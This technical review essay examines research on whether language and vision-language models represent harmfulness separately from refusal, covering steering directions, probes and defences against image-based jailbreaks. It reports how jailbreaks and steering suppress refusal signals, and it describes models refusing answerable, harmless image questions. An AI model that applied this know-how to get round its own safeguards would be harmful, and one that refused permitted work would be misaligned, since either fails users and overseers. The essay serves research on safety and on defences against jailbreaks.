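Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for signals of harmfulness and refusal at different positions in the prompt. These were the last token of the user's instruction and the last token of the whole prompt, after the fixed tokens that the chat format uses to close the user's turn. The model can use the entire request at both positions, so any difference between them reflects what it computes in between.

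One experiment averaged the hidden states of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, those of harmless requests that it answered. It then tested which average was closer to the exceptions, which were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the exceptions were closer to the average for requests of the same harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to the average for requests that the model had treated the same way, by refusing or answering.

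Zhao and colleagues computed a harm direction as the difference between the average representations of harmful and harmless requests at the end of the instruction. They report that its cosine similarity with a refusal direction was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Yet adding either direction made Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, so the refusal rate could not be used to distinguish the two directions.

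For that they designed the reply inversion task. The prompt states what the user wants and then asks, "Could this user prompt cause harm? Answer 'Certainly' if it could, otherwise 'No'." A harmful request now calls for an agreeable word and a harmless one for a word that resembles a refusal. The results took this form:

| Request | No steering | Harm direction added | Harm direction reversed | Refusal direction added |
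|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly | not applicable | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | not applicable | No | No |

Steering with the harm direction changed the answer about the cake to "Certainly", whereas on an ordinary request the same direction produces a refusal. The direction therefore cannot simply be making refusal words more likely. This is the study's best evidence that it affects how the model assesses the request.

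The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues take the unchanged "No" about the cake as a sign that the model's judgement stayed the same, but a direction that favours words of refusal would favour "No" whatever the judgement was. The same direction changed the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to "No". It more plausibly did this by pushing the model towards the word "No" than by making the model consider bomb-making harmless. If so, we can't tell from either answer what happened to the model's judgement.

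### Other explanations for the changed answer

As in many probing studies, the harm direction might represent a dangerous topic instead of harmfulness. If steering made the cake request seem to be about explosives, a model that infers harm from the topic would answer "Certainly". Computing the direction from harmful and harmless requests matched by topic would reduce this risk.

The hidden state at an instruction's last token is also prone to superficial cues, because it includes that token's own vector. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at this position in 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the last token explained how far each prompt's hidden state pointed along the direction. Among prompts with the same last token, models trained on the same recipe still ranked the prompts similarly (a corrected correlation of 0.74), so some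 signal remained.

A large enough push in any direction can also change a one-word answer. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated the reply inversion experiment on newer models. Steering along the harm direction flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. When Reblitz-Richardson used steering vectors of matched length and added a random direction for comparison, the harm direction flipped no replies in Llama and pushed them slightly towards "safe". The causal evidence from this replication therefore comes only from Qwen, where two-thirds of the replies did not change.

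Swapping the answer words would test for a bias towards "Certainly" in this kind of question. If the model had to answer "Certainly" for a safe request, steering along a direction that represents harm should change the answer from "Certainly" to "No".

### Independence from refusal in 15 models

Zhao and colleagues' claim about the two positions has held up better than the steering result. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) tests the claim on 15 chat models from four developers, using Latent Guard, a monitor that Zhao and colleagues built from their finding. Latent Guard flags a prompt if the prompt's hidden states are closer to the average for harmful prompts than to the average for harmless ones.

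Harmful requests are also the ones that models usually refuse, so a correlation between the monitor's score and refusal proves little. Mishra and colleagues therefore looked at prompts on which two models, A and B, disagreed. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the probability that A's monitor scores a prompt that A refused above one that A answered, and let $\pi_{BA}$ be the same for B. Their statistic is

$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1 .$$

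If both monitors merely detected alarming words, they would give identical scores to each prompt. One model refused each of these prompts and the other answered it, so if the shared score ranked A's refusals above B's 70% of the time, it would rank B's above A's 30% of the time, and $\Pi = 0.7 + 0.3 - 1 = 0$. A positive value means that each monitor follows its own model's decisions.

The median was 0.04 at the end of the instruction and 0.23 at the end of the prompt, compared with 0.45 for the probability that the model's reply would open with a word of refusal. The signal at the end of the instruction is therefore nearly independent of whether the model refuses. However, among harmless prompts that other models were equally likely to refuse, it still partly predicted refusals in six of the 15 models.

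A signal can be independent of refusal without measuring harm. A classifier that only counts words and doesn't use the model at all would score exactly zero on this test. Mishra and colleagues compared Latent Guard with such a classifier on 2,248 prompts, reworded so that harmful requests looked more innocent and harmless ones more alarming. When both were trained on 2,000 examples per class, Latent Guard's AUROC at the end of the instruction was 0.65 and the word-count classifier's was 0.75. A linear probe at the same position reached 0.81, about the same as classifiers trained on general-purpose sentence embeddings. The probe's one clear advantage over a linear classifier on those embeddings was on harmful requests wrapped in persuasive arguments, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher and it was ahead in all 15 models.

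Zhao and colleagues reported that Latent Guard recognised 75% of persuasion attacks on Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3, a separately trained safety classifier, recognised 17.8%. Every prompt in that test was harmful, so a monitor could raise its score by flagging more prompts, harmful or not. Mishra and colleagues also counted false alarms and found that Llama Guard 3 did better than the original Latent Guard, both on persuasion prompts and overall.

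Researchers also disagree about how jailbreaks affect the two signals. Zhao and colleagues found that some attacks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) instead reports that attacks suppress both signals before the model starts to answer. It also introduces a fine-tuning method that ties the two directions together.

### The angle between harm and refusal

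Reblitz-Richardson compared harm and refusal directions in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. When the harm direction came from the end of the instruction and the refusal direction from later in the prompt, their cosine similarity was 0.16, close to the value of 0.1 in Llama 2. When both came from the end of the instruction, it was 0.977, but the examples used to compute the two directions overlapped so much there that the comparison was nearly circular. In the model's written reasoning, where the examples overlapped less, the similarity was 0.49.

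The low values therefore come from comparing directions at different positions. Attention moves information between positions through learned linear maps, which can rotate it. The same distinction between harmful and harmless requests could lie along one direction at the end of the instruction and along an almost perpendicular one at the end of the prompt. We would expect a small cosine if harm and refusal were separate, but a single signal that the model has moved could also produce one. Mishra and colleagues' comparison of models is better evidence of separation because it does not depend on angles.

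The harm direction's relation to other moral content also varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson built a three-dimensional "moral subspace" from texts that contrast moral and neutral situations, such as returning extra change and counting it. The harm direction's overlap with this subspace was 0.46 in OLMo-3-7B and 0.18 in GPT-OSS, compared with about 0.04 expected by chance. The same method for finding a harm direction therefore seems to capture somewhat different things in the two models.

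Reblitz-Richardson also tested how much of the input to refusal comes through the harm direction. The experiment used pairs of similar requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about keeping honest records of it. It replaced part of the internal signal for one request with that of the other, and measured how far this moved the hidden state along the refusal direction. Swapping only the component along the harm direction reproduced 33% of the full effect in OLMo-3, 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. Swapping random directions in OLMo-3 had almost no effect.

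The harm direction thus has a specific influence on refusal in these models. In OLMo-3, however, it did not capture about two-thirds of the effect. The paper argues that OLMo-3's refusals depend on harm and not on wider moral content, because adding more moral directions to the swap did not increase the effect. That comparison used 42 pairs, and the interval for the difference between refusal and moral judgement included zero. In a separate test, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% of the most harmful requests, so the internal measure may not reflect its behaviour well.

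### From harm information to a refusal

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, some part of it must turn the recognition of harm into a refusal. In *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, Weng, He and colleagues (2026) examined this in 18 pairs of base and chat models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. They treated the output of each attention and feed-forward step as a separate update to the hidden state.

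To find where information about harm appears, they trained linear probes on the updates. To find where refusal appears, they converted the hidden state $h$ into a score $z_t(h)$ for each token $t$, as if the model were about to answer, and compared a set $\mathcal{R}$ of refusal tokens with a set $\mathcal{C}$ of compliance tokens:

$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_t(h)} - \log \sum_{t \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_t(h)} .$$

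The change in this score across an update measures how much more likely the update makes refusal. Weng and colleagues subtracted the average change for harmless prompts from the average change for harmful ones, so an update that makes refusal equally more likely for all prompts scores zero.

Probes detected harm more accurately from attention updates than from feed-forward updates in all 36 models, especially in early layers. In every chat model, feed-forward updates contributed more to refusal than attention updates, and their largest contributions came in late layers. Overall, the probes were no more accurate in chat models than in base models, but in every pair, feed-forward updates contributed more to refusal in the chat model than in the base model. The final quarter of the layers supplied 23% of the positive feed-forward contribution in the median base model and 64% in the median chat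 model.

Interventions supported a link between the two stages. Altering early attention outputs shifted the final refusal score. Restoring the later feed-forward updates to their original values removed much of this shift, considerably more than restoring attention updates did. In six reasoning models, probes could still detect harm while the models wrote out their reasoning, but the strong contribution to refusal appeared only just before the answer began.

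The evidence is stronger for refusal than for harm. The refusal score uses specific words, and after safety training the feed-forward steps favoured those words 4.2 times as strongly as matched control words, compared with 1.1 times before. The harm results rely on probes, which may partly be detecting alarming vocabulary, since one would expect a probe to find that in early attention layers too. Late layers may have scored highly on refusal partly because the method translates hidden states directly into words, and late layers prepare hidden states for that step.

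The exploratory study *harmfulness directions in olmo* found a similar division. Harm directions from late in pretraining had a modest effect when added to the OLMo chat model, while directions from any stage after pretraining had a much stronger one. Those later stages may have strengthened the model's response to harm. But models from those stages also refuse harmful requests, so the directions computed from them may contain more of the refusal signal.

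### Refusal on harmless images

Two studies of VLMs show that a direction can control refusal when there is no harm to detect. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, asked three VLMs 900 harmless questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images, for example because they had a false premise. They used a separate set of similar questions to compute a direction, subtracting the mean hidden state of the questions that a model tried to answer from that of the questions it declined. They balanced the two groups by question type.

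Adding this direction raised the refusal rate in all 21 combinations of model and instructions, by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points. Few of the new refusals cited safety (never more than 1.1% of the questions), and most of the rest cited missing evidence or gave no clear reason. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image, so the direction did not make them refuse everything.

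Suresh and colleagues compared the real direction with two controls: a random direction of the same length, and a direction recomputed after shuffling the "declined" and "answered" labels within each type of question. The real direction raised refusal by 4.9 to 11.9 points more than either control, and all 12 confidence intervals excluded zero. The effect is therefore unlikely to have come from disturbing the model or from the mix of question types. However, they used only one random and one shuffled direction per model, and tested them under only two of the seven sets of instructions.

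Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, studied questions that the images could answer. They told three other VLMs to abstain if an answer was uncertain or not directly visible, which made the models decline many questions that they otherwise answered. The difference between the hidden states of declined and answered questions again gave a direction. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B on two sets of questions:

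| Questions | Steering | Correct | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-v2 | None | 63% | 32% | 5% |
| VQA-v2 | Away from refusal | 81% | 9% | 10% |
| VQA-v2 | Towards refusal | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| POPE | None | 41% | 56% | 3% |
| POPE | Away from refusal | 68% | 1% | 33% |
| POPE | Towards refusal | 34% | 65% | 1% |

Gupta and Chakraborty conclude that the models still had the visual evidence and withheld it. The VQA-v2 results support this, since most of the additional answers were correct, but the POPE results do not. POPE asks yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in the picture. Steering away from refusal raised the share of correct answers by 27 points and the share of wrong answers by 30, so the additional answers were no more accurate than guessing. Refusing may have been justified on those questions.

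Their main comparison also has no random or shuffled-label direction as a control. The opposite effects of the two steering directions make a general disturbance less likely, but they do not rule out other differences between the declined and answered questions. Neither study establishes whether VLMs use the same direction to refuse harmful requests, but both show that a direction can trigger refusal in a VLM without necessarily representing harm.

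### The non-identifiability argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath object more generally to interpreting steering vectors. They call a steering vector identifiable if no other vector, apart from a rescaled version of it, has the same effect on the output for every prompt and steering strength. They argue that no steering vector meets this standard.

The proof relies on the sensitivity matrix $J$. The output here is the model's scores (logits) for the tokens in its vocabulary, so $J$ has one row for each token and one column for each of the $d$ dimensions of the hidden state. If $J$ maps some nonzero vector $v_0$ to zero, adding any multiple of $v_0$ to a steering vector leaves its local effect unchanged, so infinitely many vectors have the same local effect. The vectors that $J$ maps to zero form its null space, which has dimension $d - \operatorname{rank}(J)$.

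The algebra is correct, but it requires the rank of $J$ to be less than $d$, and the stated assumptions guarantee only that the rank is at least one. $J$ has more rows than columns because a language model's vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, while its hidden state has a few thousand dimensions. $J$ can therefore have rank $d$, in which case its null space contains only the zero vector. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge in an appendix that $d$ is the theoretical maximum rank.

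At the final layer, $J$ probably has almost full rank, because the diversity condition from the theorem on next-token prediction, which trained models almost certainly meet, implies that different final hidden states produce different probabilities. The normalisation step just before the output creates one exception, since changing the hidden state's length leaves the output almost unchanged. This null direction is the hidden state itself, so it differs between prompts and doesn't meet the definition, which requires one vector that works for all prompts. In earlier layers, $J$ may shrink some directions greatly without mapping them exactly to zero.

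Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore use an "effective rank", which ignores very small values. They report effective ranks of 57 to 63 for Llama-3.1-8B, where $d = 4{,}096$, and 116 to 139 for Qwen2.5-3B, where $d = 2{,}048$. But these figures describe how hidden states vary across 200 prompts, not $J$. Two hundred hidden states can vary in at most 199 directions, so the method would have found a large "null space" in any model. The reported null-space fractions also don't match the paper's formula. For Llama, the paper reports 94%, but the formula gives about 98.6%.

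A direction along which hidden states hardly vary can still have a large effect on the output. Reblitz-Richardson found that hidden states in OLMo-3 varied less along the refusal direction than along at least 90% of comparable random directions, yet intervening on the refusal direction changed which requests the model refused.

### Random perturbations as a test

In the main experiment, adding random perpendicular vectors changed formality, sentiment and three other traits by less than 0.2 standard deviations on average, which is usually considered negligible. In a larger test with 50 random vectors per trait, three of the ten averages exceeded 0.2, ranging from 0.24 to 0.29.

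This is a weak test because almost any steering vector would pass it. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about $1/\sqrt{4096} = 1/64$ along any given direction, so if formality depended on a single direction, random vectors would hardly affect it. A stronger test would estimate $J$ and compare vectors that should have no effect with vectors that should have a large effect.

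*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) uses the same insensitivity to random vectors as evidence that its steering direction is special. In eight models, a direction derived from each model's own response to harm-related wording raised refusal by 0.04 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1, while random perpendicular directions of the same length changed it by at most 0.02. The two findings are compatible because a random vector has little effect on steering, whether it is added to a good steering vector or used alone.

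Venkatesh and Kurapath's measurements of the logits are evidence against a large null space. Adding a vector from the null space would leave the logits unchanged. For sentiment in Qwen, steering moved the logits by a distance of 67.6, and adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by a further 62.8. Across traits and models, the random vector moved the logits between 54% and 105% as far as steering did.

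The paper emphasises a different comparison, in which adding a perpendicular vector to $v$ changed the logits less than replacing $v$ with a random vector (ratios of 0.47 to 0.73). This is expected from geometry even if there is no null space. The first change moves the hidden state by the length of one vector, and the second by the distance between two nearly perpendicular vectors, which is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long. If all directions had equal influence, the ratio would be $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, and Qwen's ratios are 0.67 to 0.73. Llama's are lower because its steering vectors move the logits more than random vectors do.

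### What carries over to harm

Harmfulness was not one of the five traits, so these numbers do not apply to it directly, but a modified version of the argument does, without any assumption about the rank of $J$. Most steering studies measure a single quantity, such as the refusal rate, instead of all the logits. The local effect of a vector $v$ on that quantity is $g^\top v$, where $g$ lists how sensitive the quantity is to each coordinate of the hidden state. Since $g^\top$ has only one row, its null space has at least $d - 1$ dimensions, so many different vectors must have the same local effect on the refusal rate.

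Each additional measurement adds a row and can rule out some of these vectors. Suppose that three coordinates of a hidden state represent harm, readiness to refuse and a dangerous topic, and that two measurements respond to them as follows:

| Measurement | Harm | Readiness to refuse | Dangerous topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal of an ordinary request | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| "Certainly" in the inverted question | 1 | −1 | 1 |

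A steering vector with 2 units of harm raises the refusal score by 2, and so does one with 1 unit of readiness to refuse. The inverted question distinguishes them, because the harm vector raises the score for "Certainly" by 2 while the refusal vector lowers it by 1. Zhao and colleagues used this question in addition to measuring the refusal rate. But a vector with 2 units of dangerous topic has the same effect as the harm vector on both measurements. Distinguishing those two requires a question whose answer depends on the topic and not on the harm, such as whether the request concerns explosives. Steering along a harm direction should not change that answer.

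## Telling harmfulness apart from input modality

A harmful request stays harmful when the user attaches an irrelevant photograph. If a VLM represents harmfulness separately from modality, a readout of harmfulness should not change either. Researchers test this with a paired design: they run the same request with and without an image and subtract one hidden state from the other, usually at the last token:

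$$\Delta h = h(\text{image}, \text{text}) - h(\text{text}) .$$

If a direction $w$ captures only harmfulness, $w^\top \Delta h$ should be close to zero whenever the image adds nothing harmful. But most images add content, so the shift $\Delta h$ reflects both what the image shows and the presence of an image. To separate these effects, some researchers use a blank image and others compare the image with a caption.

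### What a blank image does

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2025) tested three VLMs on 1,110 harmful questions, each paired with a harmless photograph not needed to answer it. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open VLM built on the language model Vicuna, gave unsafe responses to 1.9% of the questions without an image, 61.5% with the photographs and 56.9% with a blank image. Most of the increase therefore came from the presence of an image, whatever it showed. On a second dataset of 330 jailbreak prompts, a blank image raised the rate less, from 12.7% to 23.9%.

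In plots of the final layer, hidden states for inputs with and without images formed separate clusters. To undo this shift, the team proposed Cross-Modality Representation Manipulation (CMRM):

$$h^* = h_o + \alpha\,(h_t - h_c) .$$

Here $h_o$ is the hidden state for the text with the original image, $h_t$ for the text alone, and $h_c$ for the text with a meaningless image. (The paper later gives a formula that subtracts $h_t - h_c$, but only the version above moves the hidden state towards the text-only state, as intended.) One variant of CMRM computes $h_t - h_c$ separately for each request, and another uses the first principal component of these differences across a dataset.

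With $\alpha = 1$, the first variant reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of unsafe responses from 61.5% to 3.2%, and the second to 5.4%. Accuracy on ScienceQA, a test of ordinary ability, fell by about two points.

These results do not show that CMRM isolates harmfulness. Suppose the original image is blank, so that $h_o = h_c$. With $\alpha = 1$, the formula then gives $h^* = h_t$, the hidden state of the text-only request, which the model already usually refuses. CMRM removes everything the blank image added, without identifying which part affected safety.

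### Removing only the safety-related part

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, tried to remove only the part of the shift that bears on safety. Their method, ShiftDC, compares a prompt and image with the same prompt and a caption of the image. The caption conveys roughly the same content, so the difference should mostly reflect modality:

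$$m = h_{\text{image}} - h_{\text{caption}} .$$

They computed a safety direction $s$ from text-only inputs by subtracting the mean hidden state of unsafe inputs from that of safe ones. ShiftDC then removes the component of $m$ along $s$:

$$\hat h = h_{\text{image}} - \frac{m^\top s}{\|s\|^2}\, s .$$

The formula has a consequence that affects how we should read the results. If we project the corrected hidden state onto $s$, we get

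$$\hat h^\top s = h_{\text{image}}^\top s - m^\top s = h_{\text{caption}}^\top s .$$

The corrected state has the same safety score as the captioned version. After the correction, safe and unsafe image inputs separated in the researchers' plots, and the models classified them about as accurately as text inputs. But the corrected score came from the caption, so this does not show that the image's hidden state already contained the safety information.

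ShiftDC made the models safer. On MM-SafetyBench, a benchmark of harmful requests with images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful responses fell from 70.5% to 43.6% for images that combine a picture with written words. The rate for the original text-only requests was 49.2%. The score on the general benchmark MM-Vet hardly changed, going from 30.5 to 30.4.

### Do images hide harm from the model?

Zou and colleagues argue that images make harmful requests look safer to the model. They trained probes on hidden states from LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. With captions in place of images, the probes separated safe from unsafe inputs with about 90% accuracy in the middle layers. Probes trained and tested on inputs with images reached only about 65%. Text-trained probes were about 60% accurate on image inputs. They labelled roughly 95% of the safe inputs and 70% of the unsafe ones as safe.

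The shift caused by the image also pointed more directly towards the safe side when an attack succeeded. Its cosine similarity with $s$ was above 0.7 for successful attacks and below 0.2 for failed ones. However, like other directions computed from harmful and harmless text, $s$ probably mixes harm with refusal. A shift along $s$ could therefore mean that the model has become less likely to refuse, with no change in how it represents the request's harmfulness.

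Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, propose this second explanation. They argue that VLMs recognise the harm and still fail to refuse. Their main experiments used requests whose text was openly harmful, and compared each request with an image to the same text alone. They then divided the harmful requests by the model's response and computed a direction from the mean of the refused requests to the mean of those that produced harmful answers:

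$$d = \frac{\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}}{\|\mu_{\text{jail}} - \mu_{\text{ref}}\|}, \qquad s(x) = \Delta h(x)^\top d .$$

The jailbreak-related shift, $s(x)$, measures how far the image moves a request towards the group that the model answered. It was larger for harmful requests that the model answered than for those it refused, and near zero for benign inputs. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, images with more harmful content or a closer relation to the text produced larger shifts and more harmful answers.

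Wei and colleagues give three reasons to think the models still detected the harm. Linear probes on the middle and later layers separated benign inputs, harmful inputs that were refused and harmful inputs that were answered, with near-perfect F1. In a plot of two principal components, one axis separated harmful from benign inputs and the other separated refusals from harmful answers. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about risk or illegality.

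The warnings are suggestive, but the researchers found them by searching for keywords, and a model may add a warning only in response to the harmful answer it has begun to write. The probes have the same limitation as those for text-only prompts, because they can identify the harmful class from openly harmful wording, without any judgement of harm.

### Why the location of the harm matters

Much of the disagreement comes from the data:

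| | Zou and colleagues | Wei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where the harm appears | Mainly in the image | Openly in the text |
| Comparison | Same prompt with a caption | Same text without the image |
| Reference direction | From unsafe to safe text | From refused to answered harmful requests |
| Probes on inputs with images | About 65% accuracy, two classes | Near-perfect F1, three classes |

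Both sets of results can be correct. A probe can still detect harm stated in the text after an image is attached. But if the harm is in the picture and the text only refers to "this product", the hidden state at the last token may contain much less information about it. We therefore cannot conclude from Wei and colleagues' probes that models recognise harm in pictures, or from Zou and colleagues' probes that adding a picture hides harm stated in words.

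Wei and colleagues object that implicit requests move the harm into the image by rewriting the text, so the new wording may cause the failure. They also object that images convey some harms, such as fraud, poorly. The first objection is weaker against Zou and colleagues' comparison, because the captioned version keeps the rewritten prompt. Probes reached 90% accuracy with captions written by a VLM, so a model could describe enough of the relevant content in words. That content was much harder to read from the hidden state when the input was the image itself.

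JRS-Rem, a defence by Wei and colleagues, subtracts $s(x)\,d$ when the cosine similarity between $\Delta h(x)$ and $d$ exceeds 0.2. It reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's harmful responses from 84.9% to 12.4% on HADES benchmark requests that paired openly harmful text with a picture and written words. On the benchmark's implicit requests, it reduced them only from 67.0% to 35.3%, so restoring the tendency to refuse was less effective in this model when the harm was in the image. The other two models did not follow this pattern, and their harmful response rates on implicit requests fell to 9.2% and 3.6%.

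The direction $d$ more plausibly represents refusal than harmfulness, since both groups used to compute it consist of harmful requests. Shifting LLaVA-1.5-7B's representations along $d$ made it answer 67.7–80.1% of the requests it had refused. This is good evidence that $d$ affects refusal, but it does not show whether the model represented the requests as harmful.

The same study also tested the earlier corrections, with mixed results. On openly harmful requests with generated pictures from HADES, LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of harmful responses was 77.3% without a defence, 73.8% with CMRM, 67.2% with ShiftDC and 12.2% with JRS-Rem. CMRM also reduced the model's MM-Vet score from 32.1 to 15.3, a much larger loss of ability than its developers had reported on other benchmarks. JRS-Rem's direction came from other HADES requests, which gave it some advantage on HADES, but it also did well on MM-SafetyBench.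 The earlier methods worked much better on ShareGPT4V-7B, where ShiftDC reduced the rate from 58.1% to 26.4%.

*Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* reports a manual analysis of 200 unsafe responses from Qwen3-VL-8B to requests with harmless text. The results suggest that recognition can fail at two stages. Of the responses, 37% did not address the risky part of the image. The other 63% addressed it but raised no safety concern, for example by identifying a firearm and then giving advice about its parts. Seeing a firearm is different from recognising that a request is harmful, so the second group does not show that the model recognised the harm and failed to refuse.

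### Harmful videos with harmless questions

Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *V-DEAL*, tested recognition more directly in six models that accept video. They paired 5,020 harmful videos with openly harmful questions and with harmless-sounding questions on the same topics. The models gave harmful responses to 35.8% of the openly harmful questions and 48.3% of the harmless-sounding ones, while the refusal rate fell from 53.1% to 14.2%. Every model except MiniCPM-V-4.5 gave harmful responses more often to the harmless-sounding questions.

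The researchers then asked the models to describe the videos. Average accuracy on the setting, visible weapons, physical contact and number of people ranged from 81% to 96%. But a model could describe these visible details correctly without identifying the video as harmful. A more relevant check compared each model's account of the harmful intent in 300 of the videos with a reference explanation. Of the 1,800 responses, 1,619 (90%) matched the reference at least partly, and the rate was above 82% for every model.

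We can use these figures to estimate how often recognition and failure occurred together. If the same rates applied to one set of videos, the overlap would have to be at least

$$48.3\% + 89.9\% - 100\% = 38.2\% .$$

In at least 38% of cases, then, a model that could identify the intent would also have given a harmful response. This supports the view that failing to recognize the harm does not fully explain the harmful responses. But the models identified the intent when asked about the video's content, and may not have done so while answering the harmless-sounding question. Partial matches also counted as recognition.

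To examine refusal inside the models, Zhang and colleagues used existing text and image datasets to compute a difference-in-means direction between refused and other inputs. In all six models, harmful videos with harmless-sounding questions scored lower along this direction than either harmful questions without a video or the same videos with harmful questions. In InternVL3.5-8B, for example, the average scores were −0.2 for the video with a harmless-sounding question, 3.7 for the harmful question alone and 30.2 for the video with a harmful question.

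Harmful words activated the refusal direction more strongly than harmful videos did. The scores do not show how strongly the models represented harm, because the direction came from refusals.

Finally, the researchers instructed the models to summarise the visual evidence before deciding whether a request was safe. On half of the videos with harmless-sounding questions, harmful responses fell to an average of 0.8%. This fits the idea that putting visual evidence into words helps a model act on it. However, every video in that test was harmful, so a model that refused everything would have scored just as well. InternVideo2.5-8B refused 99.1% of the requests.

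### The effect of an image differs between models

Studies of LLaVA-type models might suggest that images generally weaken safety. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, found that the effect can go either way. They sent identical requests with and without a blank image and compared the responses. These are the refusal rates for harmless requests, where "borderline" means that the request sounds harmful:

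| Model | Neutral requests, without → with image | Borderline requests, without → with image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

The same manipulation raised refusals of borderline requests by about 30 points in the open model Qwen3-VL-8B. But in Pixtral-12B it increased the share of harmful requests the model carried out from 48% to 81%, and it also made LLaVA-1.5-7B less safe.

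A constant shift towards refusal would produce the pattern in Claude and GPT-4o mini, because it would push borderline requests over the refusal threshold and leave most neutral requests below it. The experiment measured only responses, so it cannot establish whether the image made the requests seem more harmful or made the models refuse more readily.

The size of the effect also depended on irrelevant properties of the image. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's refusal rate was 22 points higher with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Qwen3-VL-8B's was 16 points higher with a large blank image than with a small one. There may therefore be no single modality shift to subtract, even among images without content.

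### Refusal directions from text, applied to images

D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026), in *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, tested whether a refusal direction computed from text also works on images. At the last input token, they took the difference in means between harmful requests that a model refused and ordinary requests that it accepted, and scaled it to length 1 to get $\hat d$. They then asked VLMs to caption safe and unsafe images while amplifying whatever component the hidden state already had along this direction:

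$$\bar h = h + \alpha\,(h^\top \hat d)\,\hat d .$$

When steered at most layers, the models refused unsafe images more often than safe ones, so the direction carried over to some extent. But it was often unselective. When steered at layer 10, Gemma 3 refused 96.4% of the safe images.

This may be because, at the layer of Gemma 3 that the researchers examined, the hidden states for safe and unsafe images both had a large component along the text-derived refusal direction. Amplifying that component therefore pushed both kinds of image the same way. Yet without steering, Gemma 3 refused only 0.1% of the safe images and 18.2% of the unsafe ones, so a large component along this direction evidently does not mean the same thing for an image as for text.

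### When subtracting a constant is enough

To see how such a shift could arise and what would correct it, let the first coordinate of a hidden state be the harm axis found in text, and let the second indicate whether the input contains an image. Suppose a meaningless image and a harmless image both have the hidden state (0.9, 2).

| Input | Hidden state | After subtracting (0.9, 2) from images |
|---|---|---|
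| Harmless text | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Harmful text | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Harmless image | (0.9, 2) | (0, 0) |
| Harmful image | (1.9, 2) | (1, 0) |

A threshold of 0.5 on the first coordinate works for text but flags both images. The text-derived axis is still correct here, since harm adds exactly 1 in each modality, but an image adds another 0.9 whether or not it is harmful. Subtracting the hidden state of the meaningless image removes this offset, and the threshold then works for both modalities.

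If the harmful image were at (1.1, 2) instead, the same subtraction would move it to (0.2, 0), below the threshold of 0.5, and we would wrongly treat it as safe. Subtracting a different constant could put the two images on opposite sides of the threshold, but no constant can widen the gap of 0.2 between them.

The small gap matters once hidden states vary. Suppose that the first coordinate has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 and that half of the inputs are harmful. The threshold of 0.5 then classifies 99.4% of text inputs correctly, while even the best threshold for images classifies only 69% correctly. Stretching the axis for images would not improve this accuracy, because it would stretch the noise by the same factor.

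We can write both cases as one formula, with $H = 1$ for harmful inputs and $M = 1$ for inputs with an image:

$$h = aH + bM + kHM .$$

Subtracting a constant from the image inputs removes $b$. This is enough in the first case, where $k = 0$. In the second, $k = (-0.8, 0)$, so harm has a weaker effect along the text axis when it comes from an image. Harm might instead move image inputs in a different direction, in which case an axis derived from text would miss part of the effect.

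Training and testing a probe on images alone helps to distinguish these possibilities, because a constant shift does not affect such a probe. Zou and colleagues' probes reached only 65% accuracy under those conditions, so a constant shift cannot fully explain their results. The signal must have been weaker or harder to read linearly in those hidden states.

### Re-centring on coloured images

D'Incà and colleagues use the same kind of correction in their method, Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS). They average the model's hidden states over randomly coloured images to get $\mu_{\text{neu}}$, which requires no harmful images, and subtract it from the hidden state of each new input.

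To test the correction, they defined a separation score as the average cosine similarity between unsafe images and the refusal direction, minus the average for safe images:

$$\mathrm{Sep} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{unsafe}}\big[\cos(h, \hat d)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{safe}}\big[\cos(h, \hat d)\big] .$$

The score was close to zero in Gemma 3 and low in Qwen3-VL and InternVL 3.5. It rose after re-centring, and the researchers conclude that this step recovered safety information that the modality component had hidden.

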